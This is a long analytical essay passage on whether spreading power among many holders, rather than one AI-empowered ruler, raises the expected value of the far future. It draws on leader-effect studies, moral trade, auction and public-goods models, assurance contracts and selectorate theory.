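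The traits that help people gain power also matter. Being willing to hurt rivals may help an ambitious politician, but wanting to hurt people could waste effort and drive away allies. If the route to power favours only this willingness, a secure ruler might have fairly ordinary aims.

Adding power holders does little to reduce the selection effect if they all gain power in the same way. A dozen conspirators who recruit one another may be no better than their leader. But if everyone alive has a share of power, nobody has to compete to become a ruler, and the rulers' average values are those of the public.

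### Evidence from leaders who died in office

A ruler's values matter only if rulers can change the course of events. Tolstoy thought no individual could, and Marx thought historical conditions left leaders with few real choices. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether national leaders affect economic growth. A weak economy can bring down a leader, so they studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of such deaths is essentially random. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

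Growth fluctuates anyway, so Jones and Olken asked whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally would. Their measure, J, is the variance of the change in growth around a leader's death, divided by the variance expected if leaders made no difference:

J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ)/σ².

Here T is the number of years in each period, σ is the standard deviation of annual growth from causes other than the leader, ρ is the correlation in quality between successive leaders, and θ is the change in annual growth when leader quality rises by one standard deviation. If leaders don't matter, θ is 0 and J is 1. Jones and Olken found that J was about 1.31. With T at 5, σ at 6 percentage points and ρ at 0, this makes θ about 1.5 percentage points a year. For autocrats alone, J was 1.62 and θ was 2.1 points, and the effects were stronger where there were no political parties. They detected no effect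 for democratic leaders.

The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death, but other countries grew more slowly after losing a leader. Replacing a leader who died was like drawing again from the same pool of possible leaders, so the new one could be better or worse.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different test: they shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served, keeping each leader's length of tenure, and checked whether the real order explained growth better than the shuffled ones. It did, and the effect was again larger in autocracies. But Easterly and Pennings, in *Leader Value Added*, estimated each leader's contribution separately and found that few had a statistically significant effect, and that leaders of non-democratic countries were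 no more likely to have one. They also found that average growth during a leader's tenure is a very poor measure of that leader's contribution, so the Chinese figures illustrate the idea, but we can't tell from them how much Mao himself mattered. Overall, the evidence that leaders matter is stronger than the evidence that autocrats matter more than democratic leaders do.

None of these studies can show how much rulers would differ in their use of the far future. Nearly everyone wants economic growth, so growth rates mostly reflect how well leaders pursued a widely shared aim, not how much their ultimate aims differed. A ruler with obedient AI could also have a much larger effect than any twentieth-century autocrat. Jones and Olken's method depends on leaders dying and being replaced. After Samora Machel of Mozambique died in 1986, his successor moved the country from a one-party communist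 state towards free markets and multi-party democracy. No successor could make such a change if a ruler had used AI to lock in their values.

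## Moral trade between people with different values

People who want very different futures can sometimes strike a deal that gives each of them nearly everything they want. The neutral model, in which the number of rulers makes no difference, leaves out such deals. If rulers can make them, one person with good values among ten thousand rulers might secure far more than a ten-thousandth of the future's value.

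A moral trade is an exchange that each side accepts because it makes the world better according to that side's moral views. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants fewer animals to suffer, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he likes vegetarian food and would find giving up meat only a little inconvenient. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty, though not enough to give 1% of her income for that reason alone. They agree that she will give the 1% and he will stop eating meat. The poor get several hundred dollars more each year, and Victoria roughly doubles the animal suffering she prevents.

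People can trade even when they disagree completely about an issue. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each would then expect the two political donations together to help their side only as much as a single $500 donation. So each should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

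Ord's definition is broader and covers any trade that differences in moral views make possible. It includes Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat, even though the stranger would gain only money. Many of the most promising deals over the far future would likewise give one side what it thinks is right and the other what it wants for itself.

### Trust

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria can't watch Paul at every meal, so she needs assurance that he is keeping his promise. Friends can take each other's word, and strangers can inspect receipts or put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Victoria will find it harder to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway, in which case her payment makes no difference. A contract can't settle that, and Paul himself may not know. Some people might even start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop.

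Americans seem willing to make such trades, at least in surveys. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, asked 2,244 of them to imagine redirecting a $100 political donation to a charity if someone on the other side did the same. About 86% accepted when the donations were for Democrats and Republicans, and 73% when they were for and against abortion rights. In a second survey, conducted in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 83% of Democrats and Republicans accepted a similar deal, as did 78% of strong partisans. The most common specific worry in the first survey was that the other person wouldn't keep their word.

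The money was imaginary, so these figures may overstate how many people would really trade. A website called Repledge, which planned to cancel out real donations to the two parties in the 2012 election, closed before anyone traded. Ord suspects it closed because of unresolved legal questions, while Pelc says it ran out of money.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that advanced AI will remove many of these obstacles. AI negotiators could search for deals at almost no cost, and AI could make unbreakable contracts. Such contracts would stop Paul from cheating, but they wouldn't help Victoria find out what he would have done without the deal.

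### Where large gains come from

Tomasik illustrates compromise with a race between two groups to build the first human-level AI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for both.

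Tomasik then imagines a deal that removes 60% of the suffering animals. The welfarists first remove those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species and replace other animals with lifelike robots or simulations that don't suffer. If both sides rate this outcome at 60, both prefer it to fighting. The deal works because each side can give up things that matter more to the other. The ecologists care most about variety and majestic animals, while the welfarists care about the total amount of suffering.

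The terms of a moral trade depend on each side's power. A side with a 10% chance of winning can't expect much more than a tenth of what the two sides are fighting over, however good its values are, unless it wants things the other side hardly values.

Several differences between people could make trade over the cosmos worthwhile:

- **Location.** Some people may care about our own solar system much more than about distant galaxies, while others don't mind where good things happen.
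- **Time.** People who want to help those now alive need resources soon. More patient people could let them go first in exchange for a larger share later.
- **Risk.** It may be impossible to know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. People who don't mind the gamble could take the uncertain galaxies and leave the safe ones to others.

Tomasik likens the gains from differing risk attitudes to those from insurance. Someone who wants only one immortal copy of herself would get all she wants from a guaranteed billionth of the cosmos, but almost nothing from a one-in-a-billion chance of ruling all of it.

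Differences over location could produce the largest gains from trade. Suppose that 999 people in every thousand want the Milky Way full of thriving human societies and don't care what happens elsewhere, while the remaining person wants as much happiness as possible, valued linearly and regardless of location. Everyone starts with an equal share of each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Without trade, the minority controls 0.1% of everything and gets 0.1% of the value it would get from controlling it all. It could swap its 0.1% of the Milky Way for the majority's share of every other galaxy. The majority would then have the whole Milky Way, which is all it wants. The minority would lose only a 20-billionth of the value it could have had, and its outcome would be almost a thousand times better than without trade.

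The majority might hold out for better terms, since it would give up far more territory than it received. But the minority has little else to offer, and the majority has no use for the galaxies it would keep.

This trade may be easier to make early. Forethought warns that people who are already very rich may have satisfied all their modest wants, leaving only wants that are linear and hard to satisfy. Tomasik thinks the best time to divide the cosmos is before the first spacecraft leave. A message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, takes about 55 million years to reach the centre, and it might be impossible to check whether distant settlers were keeping a bargain. An early division would work only if the settlers' values stayed the same for billions of years, which Tomasik considers hard to achieve.

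People can also gain without dividing resources, by creating a hybrid good, which serves two views at once. If one person loves red things and another loves cubes, red cubes are a hybrid good. More realistically, a group that values only bliss and a group that mainly values wisdom could build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If each group would rate that society at 0.9, both do much better than if each had half the resources for itself.

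### Why linear views gain little from each other

Suppose two people with linear values each control half of all resources, and each thinks the other's favourite use of them is worthless. Without trade, each gets 0.5 by their own view. If they instead devote everything to a hybrid good that both rate at h, each gets h, so trade multiplies the value by

h/0.5 = 2h.

If h is 0.6, each gains 20%. If h is below 0.5, they do better by keeping their resources separate. Even if h is 0.99999, trade only doubles what each of them gets, as Forethought notes in its essay on moral public goods. For trade to multiply value by 100, a hundred people with equal shares would need a single good that each of them considered nearly ideal.

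Swapping different kinds of resources has the same limit. Tomasik imagines one group that needs stars to power simulations of flourishing minds, and another that needs iron from planets to make paperclips. If each starts with half the stars and half the planets, they can double what each gets by trading until the first group has all the stars and the second has all the planets.

Someone with a smaller share of resources can gain more in principle, but the other side has to gain too. Suppose one person has 1% of the resources and another has 99%. A hybrid good could make the first person a hundred times better off only if the second rated it at 0.99 or higher. If the second person rated it at 0.9, they would lose by devoting more than a tenth of all resources to it, so the first person could become at most ten times better off.

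Such good compromises are probably rare among linear views. If the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, a use that is nearly ideal by one view is unlikely to be nearly ideal by another. (People with linear values may gain much more by jointly funding something they all value slightly.)

People with similar values can be especially poor trading partners. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can't compromise by worshipping both gods, because each thinks worship of the other's god is worthless. But either could help protect the environment in return for Claudia's help with worship. Similarly, two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best might want the same galaxies for different purposes, while someone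 who cares only about Earth's wildlife would happily let either have them.

Pelc similarly argues that political trade works best between people who each care intensely about an issue that matters little to the other. As more issues line up with party loyalty, such pairs become harder to find. A council of rulers split into two camps that disagreed about everything might therefore have less to trade than one whose members each cared most about a different issue.

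Pelc also argues that trade can only narrow the gap between people's values, and that each side would still prefer the other to share its values. By this argument, disagreement among rulers is not an advantage in itself. But if nobody knows who has good values, a larger and more varied group is more likely to include someone who does, and trade may let that person achieve a lot.

### One good ruler among many

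Forethought's essay on moral diversity works this out in a model that it credits to MacAskill. The model has three kinds of power holder:

- **Bodhisattvas** want to fill as much of the universe as possible with societies of diverse, flourishing beings. The model assumes that this is the right aim.
- **Rivals** also have linear values, but they want something incompatible, such as untouched space or endless copies of themselves.
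- **Easygoers** have easily satisfied values, and might want little beyond a happy human civilisation in the Milky Way.

The power holders bid for galaxies in an auction. Easygoers are by far the largest group, and they push up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours. More distant galaxies stay cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals buy them all. If bodhisattvas and rivals are equally rich on average, they divide the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers, B and R. Almost all the galaxies are distant, so the value of the future is about B/(B + R).

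Now let each of N power holders independently have a probability p of being a bodhisattva and a probability q of being a rival. The chance that everyone is an easygoer is (1 − p − q)^N. In that case nobody buys the distant galaxies, and the future is worth almost nothing on this scale. Otherwise, at least one person wants them. Each person who does is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so on average that is also the bodhisattvas' share, however many buyers there are. The expected value is therefore

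E[V] = [p/(p + q)] × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another one in 10,000 is a rival, the model gives these results:

| Number of power holders | Expected value with trade | Expected value without trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.01% |

In a small group, each extra person adds another chance of including a bodhisattva, who would probably face no competition for the distant galaxies, so doubling the group almost doubles the expected value. Once the group is large enough to include several bodhisattvas and rivals, newcomers mostly compete with existing members, and the expected value levels off at p/(p + q). This happens when N is well above 1/(p + q), which is 5,000 here. Compared with having one ruler, spreading power can multiply the expected value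 by at most 1/(p + q).

The results depend heavily on p, and Forethought's range for it runs from one person in a million to one in four. Forethought assumes that a bodhisattva needs a strong commitment to using most of their resources for good, a sound way of reflecting on their values, and the right moral intuitions to start from. It guesses that 0.1% to 50% of people have the commitment, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect well, and that 1% to 100% of those remaining have the right intuitions. The ends of the range come from multiplying the three low figures together and the three high figures together.

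At the top of that range, a dozen randomly chosen people would almost certainly include a bodhisattva, while at the bottom, a thousand people would have only a 0.1% chance of including one. The model is therefore more useful for showing how the number of power holders matters than for choosing a number.

According to the essay, rivals could be about as common as bodhisattvas, because both must have the unusual trait of caring about very distant places and times. The formula does not assume that the bodhisattvas are right. Someone who thought space should stay untouched could swap the labels and would have the same reason to want a large group of power holders.

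The formula also assumes that the power holders are drawn independently from the population, so a group that shares a single outlook would again count as one ruler.

### Would a satisfied ruler waste the rest?

The lone ruler does so badly in the model because an easygoer with no one to trade with leaves the distant galaxies unused. But most people have some altruistic wishes, and their selfish wants are usually satisfied before their altruistic ones. A ruler who already had everything they wanted for themselves in the Milky Way might use the other galaxies to do good because they had no other use for them.

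*Convergence and Compromise* agrees that very rich people would spend most of their resources on whichever desires are slowest to be satisfied. But those desires could be selfish. For example, a ruler might want ever more copies of themselves, or want to collect galaxies or fill them with shrines to themselves. Billionaires today own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

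We can add this possibility to the model. Let g be the average value that easygoers achieve with the distant galaxies when nobody else wants them. The expected value becomes

E[V] = [p/(p + q)] × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N] + g(1 − p − q)^N.

If g is 1%, the expected value under a lone ruler rises from 0.01% to about 1%, while with 10,000 power holders it stays at about 43%. Spreading power still helps a lot, but it multiplies the expected value by about 43 rather than 4,300.

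Adding power holders raises the expected value only if g is below p/(p + q), which is 50% in this example. If g is higher, adding them lowers it, because rivals buy galaxies that a satisfied ruler would have used well. If easygoers were as generous as today's billionaires and spent every donation perfectly, g would be about 6%. Billionaires may be a poor guide, though, because easygoers would have far more to spare, with 20 billion galaxies beyond their own needs.

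### Could people without power ask for the galaxies?

A satisfied ruler could also give away the distant galaxies. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, a world of eight billion people has 800,000 of them, along with 800,000 rivals. If the ruler let anyone claim the unwanted galaxies, the expected value would be about 50%, the same as if everyone had held power from the start.

The model assumes this doesn't happen. People without power would have little to trade if AI did all the work, so they would depend on the ruler's goodwill. Forethought's essay on moral diversity, in discussing how rare moral insights might spread, suggests that people in this position might be afraid to push for unusual values, and that power holders might not take them seriously. A ruler might also refuse because a civilisation in another galaxy could one day become a threat.

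But giving away something you don't want takes very little goodwill. The assumption that a ruler would refuse to do so is plausible if the ruler is paranoid or enjoys owning everything, and much less plausible for an ordinary person who happened to end up in charge. The case for spreading power in this model therefore depends partly on the selection effect, since the people most likely to seize power may also be the least likely to share what they don't need.

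### Are rivals really rare?

Most people today care little about distant galaxies, but Forethought's essay on moral diversity suggests that people might come to want far more resources after reflecting on their values, satisfying their other wants, or gaining technology that lets them enjoy vast resources personally.

If bodhisattvas stay at one in 10,000 but one person in ten is a rival, the expected value can't rise above 0.1%, which is only ten times the expected value with a lone ruler. A few dozen power holders are enough to get close to that limit. Trade raises the expected value here only because easygoers are willing to sell, so if everyone is either a bodhisattva or a rival (p + q = 1), the expected value is p for any number of rulers, as in the neutral model.

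Forethought's two essays point to very different answers. *Convergence and Compromise* guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear values as among people in general, which would be true if about one person in ten had linear values of some kind. If these altruists are the bodhisattvas, and one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the limit is 0.1%. It is 50% if rivals are as rare as bodhisattvas. Both essays present their figures as rough guesses, and there is very little evidence about what people would want if they had galaxies to spare.

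### When majorities can ban what minorities value

The auction protects minorities where voting may not. Suppose most power holders find the idea of artificial minds slightly distasteful, while a few bodhisattvas want to fill distant galaxies with them. The majority would have to outbid the bodhisattvas to stop them in an auction, and few people would pay much to prevent something they would never see. In a vote, the majority could ban artificial minds everywhere without giving anything up. *Convergence and Compromise* warns of such bans and adds that people may vote to show loyalty to their group, so even a ban that hardly anyone cared about could pass.

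In the original model, a lone ruler would be the better choice only if the risk of a ban were extremely high. With 10,000 power holders, even a 99% chance of a ban that destroyed all the value would leave an expected value of about 0.4%, compared with 0.01% for one ruler. But if rivals are common, spreading power multiplies the expected value by at most ten in the example above, and a 90% chance of a ban would cancel that gain.

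A minority could try to win concessions from the majority by trading votes. Ord notes that a senator from a small party who holds the balance of power can support several government bills in return for one policy they care about deeply. Voters can also trade with each other. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched Ralph Nader's supporters in closely fought states with Al Gore's supporters in safe ones so they could swap votes. This gave Gore votes where they could affect the result without reducing Nader's national total. But one person in 10,000 will seldom hold the balance of power, and may have few votes that others would want to trade for.

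The majority might also find the offer insulting. In Pelc's first survey, people who had just read about vote trading in Congress were less willing to accept a moral trade, the opposite of what Pelc had expected. Tomasik cites research in which offering people money to give up a sacred value made them more stubborn, while offering to give up another sacred value in return sometimes worked. A majority that considered artificial minds sacrilegious might therefore refuse any number of galaxies but accept a promise to leave its holy places untouched.

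A constitution could instead give each power holder secure rights over their own galaxies, so that no majority could ban what they did there. But Ord points out that a moral trade is only sure to improve the world in the eyes of the people who make it, and others may think it makes things worse. Rights strong enough to protect the bodhisattvas would also protect owners who wanted to do harm, and some of them might use threats to get what they couldn't get by trading.

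## Paying for goods that everyone values a little

By trading with each other, two people with linear values and equal resources can at most double what each of them gets. A million such people could each gain a thousandfold by jointly paying for a moral public good that they all value slightly, such as an end to extreme poverty. But once the good exists, it benefits everyone who wanted it, whether or not they paid, so each person would rather let others pay.

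Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. So everyone might be willing to contribute, but only if everyone else did. He thought public pressure could solve the problem in small communities, but much less easily in large, impersonal ones.

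In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, each of whom earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Each noble cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants put together, and a 1% rise in income is worth the same to anyone. A dollar is therefore worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. So a noble who gives a peasant a dollar gets only a cent's worth of satisfaction. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants get $1,000, and each noble gets $10 worth of satisfaction for their dollar. Every noble would therefore refuse to donate but vote for the tax. The nobles' favourite tax rate, if the revenue is shared equally among everyone, is about 45%, which leaves the two classes with equal total incomes.

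Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor applied this reasoning to the far future in a February 2026 essay for Forethought. Few people will ever visit a distant galaxy, so most of what people could gain from its use would be moral or ideological.

### A thousandfold gain

Suppose a million people each own one galaxy. They can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations. If each person decides separately, they all make copies. But if they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for them than one galaxy of copies.

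More generally, let person i's satisfaction be

uᵢ = xᵢ + m × g,

where xᵢ is what they spend on their idiosyncratic good, g is what everyone together spends on the shared good, and m is the weight they give the shared good relative to the idiosyncratic one. N people have one unit of resources each. If they all spend it on themselves, each gets 1. If they all spend it on the shared good, each gets mN. The deal can leave nobody worse off only if mN is at least 1, so

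N ≥ 1/m.

In the example, m is 1/1,000, so at least a thousand people must take part. A lone ruler who owned everything would get N from copies and only mN from the shared good, so they would never fund the shared good if m were below 1.

The number of people is a good guide only if they have similar resources. Under a flat tax, someone who owns a fraction s of all resources gains from the deal only if s is no larger than m. A person with 1% of the million galaxies could fill 10,000 of them with copies, but would value a million galaxies of flourishing civilisations no more highly than 1,000 galaxies of copies, so they would vote against the tax however many other people there were.

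If flourishing civilisations are the best use of resources, this deal raises the value of the future from almost nothing to almost 1 without changing anybody's values. It also makes the strength of people's altruism less important. In a group of a million, someone who gives the shared good a weight of one half and someone who gives it 1/2,000 would both vote to spend everything on it. What they care about matters much more, because a million people could also agree to fund something worthless.

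There is little evidence about how large m would be. Forethought's essay on moral diversity guesses that it lies between one in a million and 1, with each factor of ten equally likely. On that guess, a thousand power holders have an even chance of being enough, and a million are almost certainly enough. The essay argues that m is unlikely to be much smaller, partly because such a weak preference may be indistinguishable from having no preference. People who valued the shared good that little might also do better by agreeing with a smaller group to fund something else, as nationalists might fund the glory of their own nation. The essay on moral public goods expresses less confidence in this limit and describes an m as low as one in a few billion as somewhat plausible.

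### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought adds ordinary needs to the model. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and everything costs $1 a unit. Each person's satisfaction is

uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here xᵢ is spending on basics such as food and shelter, yᵢ is spending on copies of oneself, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. People value basics highly at first, but each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the last.

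An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√xᵢ) to the buyer's satisfaction, which falls to 0.025 when xᵢ reaches $400. Beyond that point, a dollar adds more if spent on copies. A sole ruler therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest of the $100 trillion on copies. In an uncoordinated crowd, each person spends $400 of their $10,000 on basics and the other $9,600 on copies. Nobody buys the shared good, because a dollar of it adds only 5 × 10⁻¹² to the buyer's satisfaction.

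If the crowd can coordinate, each person who gives up a dollar gets $10 billion of the shared good, which adds 0.05 to their satisfaction. That is twice what a dollar of copies adds, so nobody buys copies. Once each person has spent $100 on basics, it is also more than another dollar of basics would add.

| Who decides | Basics | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sole ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
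| Uncoordinated crowd | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Coordinated crowd | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's satisfaction from 260 to 505. The gain is much smaller than in the first example because people here value copies five billion times as much as the shared good. A deal to fund the shared good is therefore worthwhile only if about five billion people take part, and ten billion is just twice that. Four billion people would spend nothing on the shared good, even if they coordinated perfectly.

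### When private wants diminish or run out

The case for spreading power is weaker if people's private wants are easier to satisfy. The table below shows the share of all resources that goes to the shared good when one person is in charge and when 100 people are. In the first row, additional private spending gradually adds less satisfaction, and each person's satisfaction is √xᵢ + 0.1√g, where xᵢ now covers all private spending. In the second, each person wants only one unit for themselves, the world has 1,000 units, and the shared good has a weight of 0.005. In the third, everyone gives 5% of their budget to shared goods, whatever those goods cost.

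| Private wants | Sole ruler | Uncoordinated crowd | Coordinated crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diminish gradually | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Stop at a fixed amount | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Take a fixed share of the budget | 5% | 5% | 5% |

When wants diminish gradually, a sole ruler funds more of the shared good than an uncoordinated crowd does. The ruler has so much that another private luxury adds little, while each member of the crowd still has private wants worth spending on. Let B be the world's total resources. Forethought derives a condition for each case, and with the square roots used here the conditions reduce to

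g/(B − g) = k²/N for the uncoordinated crowd, k² for the ruler, and k²N for the coordinated crowd,

where k is the 0.1 in front of √g. So if people can't coordinate, spreading power among more of them reduces spending on the shared good.

When people want only a fixed amount of private goods, a sole ruler can spend more on shared goods than even a coordinated crowd of 100, because the ruler has only one person's private wants to satisfy. Coordination doesn't help in this example because a unit of private goods is worth 1 to its owner, while a unit contributed by each of the 100 people would buy shared goods worth only 0.5 to each of them. If the shared good had a weight of 0.02 instead, the coordinated crowd would spend everything on it, slightly more than the ruler would.

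The ruler's advantage is also small unless people's private wants are vast. If eight billion people each wanted only one galaxy, 12 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would be left for shared goods, compared with nearly all under a sole ruler. If each person wanted only one star, the difference would be negligible.

People today may divide their budgets between selfish and moral spending in fixed shares. Forethought points out that people who learn a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely give a much larger part of their income. One explanation is that each person's selfish and moral sides bargain over the budget and settle on a fixed split. The total given then doesn't depend on the number of power holders or their ability to coordinate. But someone like this cares about how much they give rather than how much of the good exists, so for them it isn't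 really a public good. The split may also change with wealth. If selfish spending has diminishing returns and moral spending doesn't, richer people give a larger share, so a sole ruler would give more than several power holders with the same total wealth.

Forethought considers linear preferences plausible for the far future, when people may have satisfied all their modest wants. Present behaviour offers limited support for the linear model. Rich democracies can tax their citizens to relieve poverty abroad, yet most have never met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. If voters had linear preferences and cared enough to support any such tax, they should want to spend nearly everything beyond their basic needs on relieving poverty abroad. But voters today are far from having satisfied their private wants, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how people who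 own galaxies would behave.

Christiano also doubts that fixed weights describe real altruism. With fixed weights, even someone who cares ten million times as much about themselves as about a stranger must care 800 times as much about eight billion strangers together as about themselves. Such a person would become radically altruistic if they gained enough power, which doesn't sound like most people. Christiano thinks people give to charity much as they chip in for a local park, as their part of a collective project. If so, someone who ruled alone might lose one of the main reasons people have for giving.

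### Why voluntary deals break down

In the example with a million galaxies, each person gets 1,000 if everyone contributes their galaxy to the shared good. Someone who secretly keeps their own galaxy for copies while everyone else contributes gets 999.999 from the shared good and 1 from the copies, or almost 1,001. Everyone therefore has an incentive to free-ride, but if they all do, each gets only 1.

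Unbreakable contracts could stop the trading partners Ord describes from cheating, but not from free-riding, because a free-rider never signs a contract. Forethought was at first optimistic about voluntary contracts but later became sceptical.

One possible solution is an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign. If everybody has to sign, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal voids the contract. Even if each of a million people had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing by mistake, the contract would fail 63% of the time.

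A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign can survive some refusals, but it brings back free-riding. Suppose each signatory pays $1 if the contract succeeds, and a fraction q of N people must sign. Success is worth mqN dollars to everyone. A person's signature helps them only if exactly qN − 1 others sign, and if more sign, it costs them a dollar for nothing. Let X be the number of others who sign. People are indifferent between signing and refusing when

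Pr[X = qN − 1] × (mqN − 1) = Pr[X ≥ qN].

With 1,000 people, a 90% threshold and m at 1%, success is worth $9 to each person. The equation balances when each person has about an 89.5% chance of signing, so the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

In larger groups, a single signature is even less likely to decide the outcome. With 100 million people and m at 0.001%, success is worth $900 to each person and costs each signatory $1. But if the expected number of signatures is exactly at the threshold, the chance that one more decides the outcome is about 1 in 7,500. On average, signing is worth about 12 cents and costs about 50 cents, so people refuse and the contract almost never succeeds. If m is 0.1% instead, success is worth $90,000 to each person, and the contract succeeds about 99% of the time. Assurance contracts can therefore work in very large groups, but only when the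 gains are enormous.

Other voluntary schemes have similar problems. Some contracts pay signatories a small sum if too few people sign, but this doesn't stop people from free-riding in the hope that the contract will succeed without them. Quadratic funding encourages donations by matching them, but someone has to supply the matching money. Forethought cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that certain kinds of one-off voluntary scheme cannot guarantee that everyone contributes to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Schemes with repeated rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, might do better, but Forethought has spent less time examining them.

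Advanced technology could also create a new way to free-ride by letting people edit their own values. Someone who expected a deal could stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask them to pay. Others would then fund what that person had originally wanted. Everyone has the same incentive, so the deal could collapse before anyone proposed it. The organiser could commit in advance to including everyone who had ever cared about the good, but people might try to change their values first.

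Forethought therefore prefers widely shared power under one government, or a small number of governments, that can tax people for goods they vote for. On this view, millions of independent states or property owners with no common tax would be a bad arrangement, even if they divided the galaxies equally. Christiano describes a milder version of the problem between countries. If people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each government acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, though everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%.

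Taxation forces people to pay for goods they don't care about, and a minority's favourite goods may get nothing. A majority could also vote for a shared good that is worth less than the private spending it replaces. Forethought's examples are excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which it considers harmful, and vast nature preserves in space, which it considers worthless. Even a worthwhile shared good could be much less valuable than the best alternative. For example, humans might fund societies of happy human-like minds when other kinds of mind could experience far more joy with the same resources. Shared funding therefore raises the value of the future only if the goods people want in common are better than the ones they want separately.

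### Cooperating with distant civilisations

A lone ruler might still fund shared goods if they thought their choice was linked to those of similar decision-makers elsewhere in the universe. This idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, assumes that the universe, or a larger multiverse, contains huge numbers of agents who reason in similar ways but can never affect one another. A ruler who chooses flourishing civilisations over copies of themselves would have evidence that many others are making the corresponding choice.

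The ruler cares about flourishing civilisations wherever they are, but mostly has no interest in other rulers' copies of themselves. Ignoring differences in how closely the agents' choices are linked, Forethought gives the resulting multiplier as

(correlated agents who share the ruler's moral aims) ÷ (correlated agents who share the ruler's idiosyncratic aims).

If a trillion correlated agents share the ruler's moral aims but only a thousand share the ruler's idiosyncratic ones, the multiplier is a billion. A ruler who gave the shared good a weight of one in a million would then value a dollar spent on it a thousand times as much as a dollar spent on copies. Forethought suggests the true multiplier could exceed 10³⁰.

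This kind of cooperation would make the distribution of power on Earth matter much less, since a dictator would get the same multiplier as anyone else. It would also remove the incentive to free-ride, because a ruler who chose copies would have to expect the others to do the same.

But the ruler has to accept the reasoning. A ruler who considers only what their choice causes would ignore agents they can't affect. The choice is also evidence about distant agents only if their decisions are correlated with the ruler's. The essay's three authors disagree about how often agents who decide in similar ways would have different idiosyncratic aims, and so about the size of the multiplier. If one potential ruler in five acted on the argument, a lone ruler's expected spending on the shared good would rise from nothing to about a fifth of all resources. That would still be far less than a coordinated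 crowd spends in the linear model.

### Evidence from ruling coalitions

There is some historical evidence that governments provide more public goods when they depend on more people. Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson developed with Alastair Smith, assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. Leaders can reward the coalition with private goods, such as opportunities for corruption, or with public goods that benefit everyone.

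Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2026), in *Political Life Cycles*, write the leader's budget as

pg + Wz ≤ R,

where R is revenue, g is the amount of public goods, p is their unit cost, W is the size of the coalition and z is the private reward to each member. A larger coalition makes private rewards more expensive but doesn't change the cost of public goods. If each supporter's satisfaction is √g + √z, the cheapest way to keep supporters happy is to spend W/p times as much on public goods as on private rewards. With p at 1,000, a leader with 100 supporters spends a tenth as much on public goods as on private rewards, and a leader with 100,000 supporters spends a hundred times as much.

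This resembles the condition N ≥ 1/m, because in both cases a shared good becomes better value as more people benefit from each dollar. But coalition members benefit personally from roads, clinics and national security. The theory doesn't depend on them caring about strangers, so evidence for it is only indirect evidence that larger groups would pay for good uses of distant galaxies.

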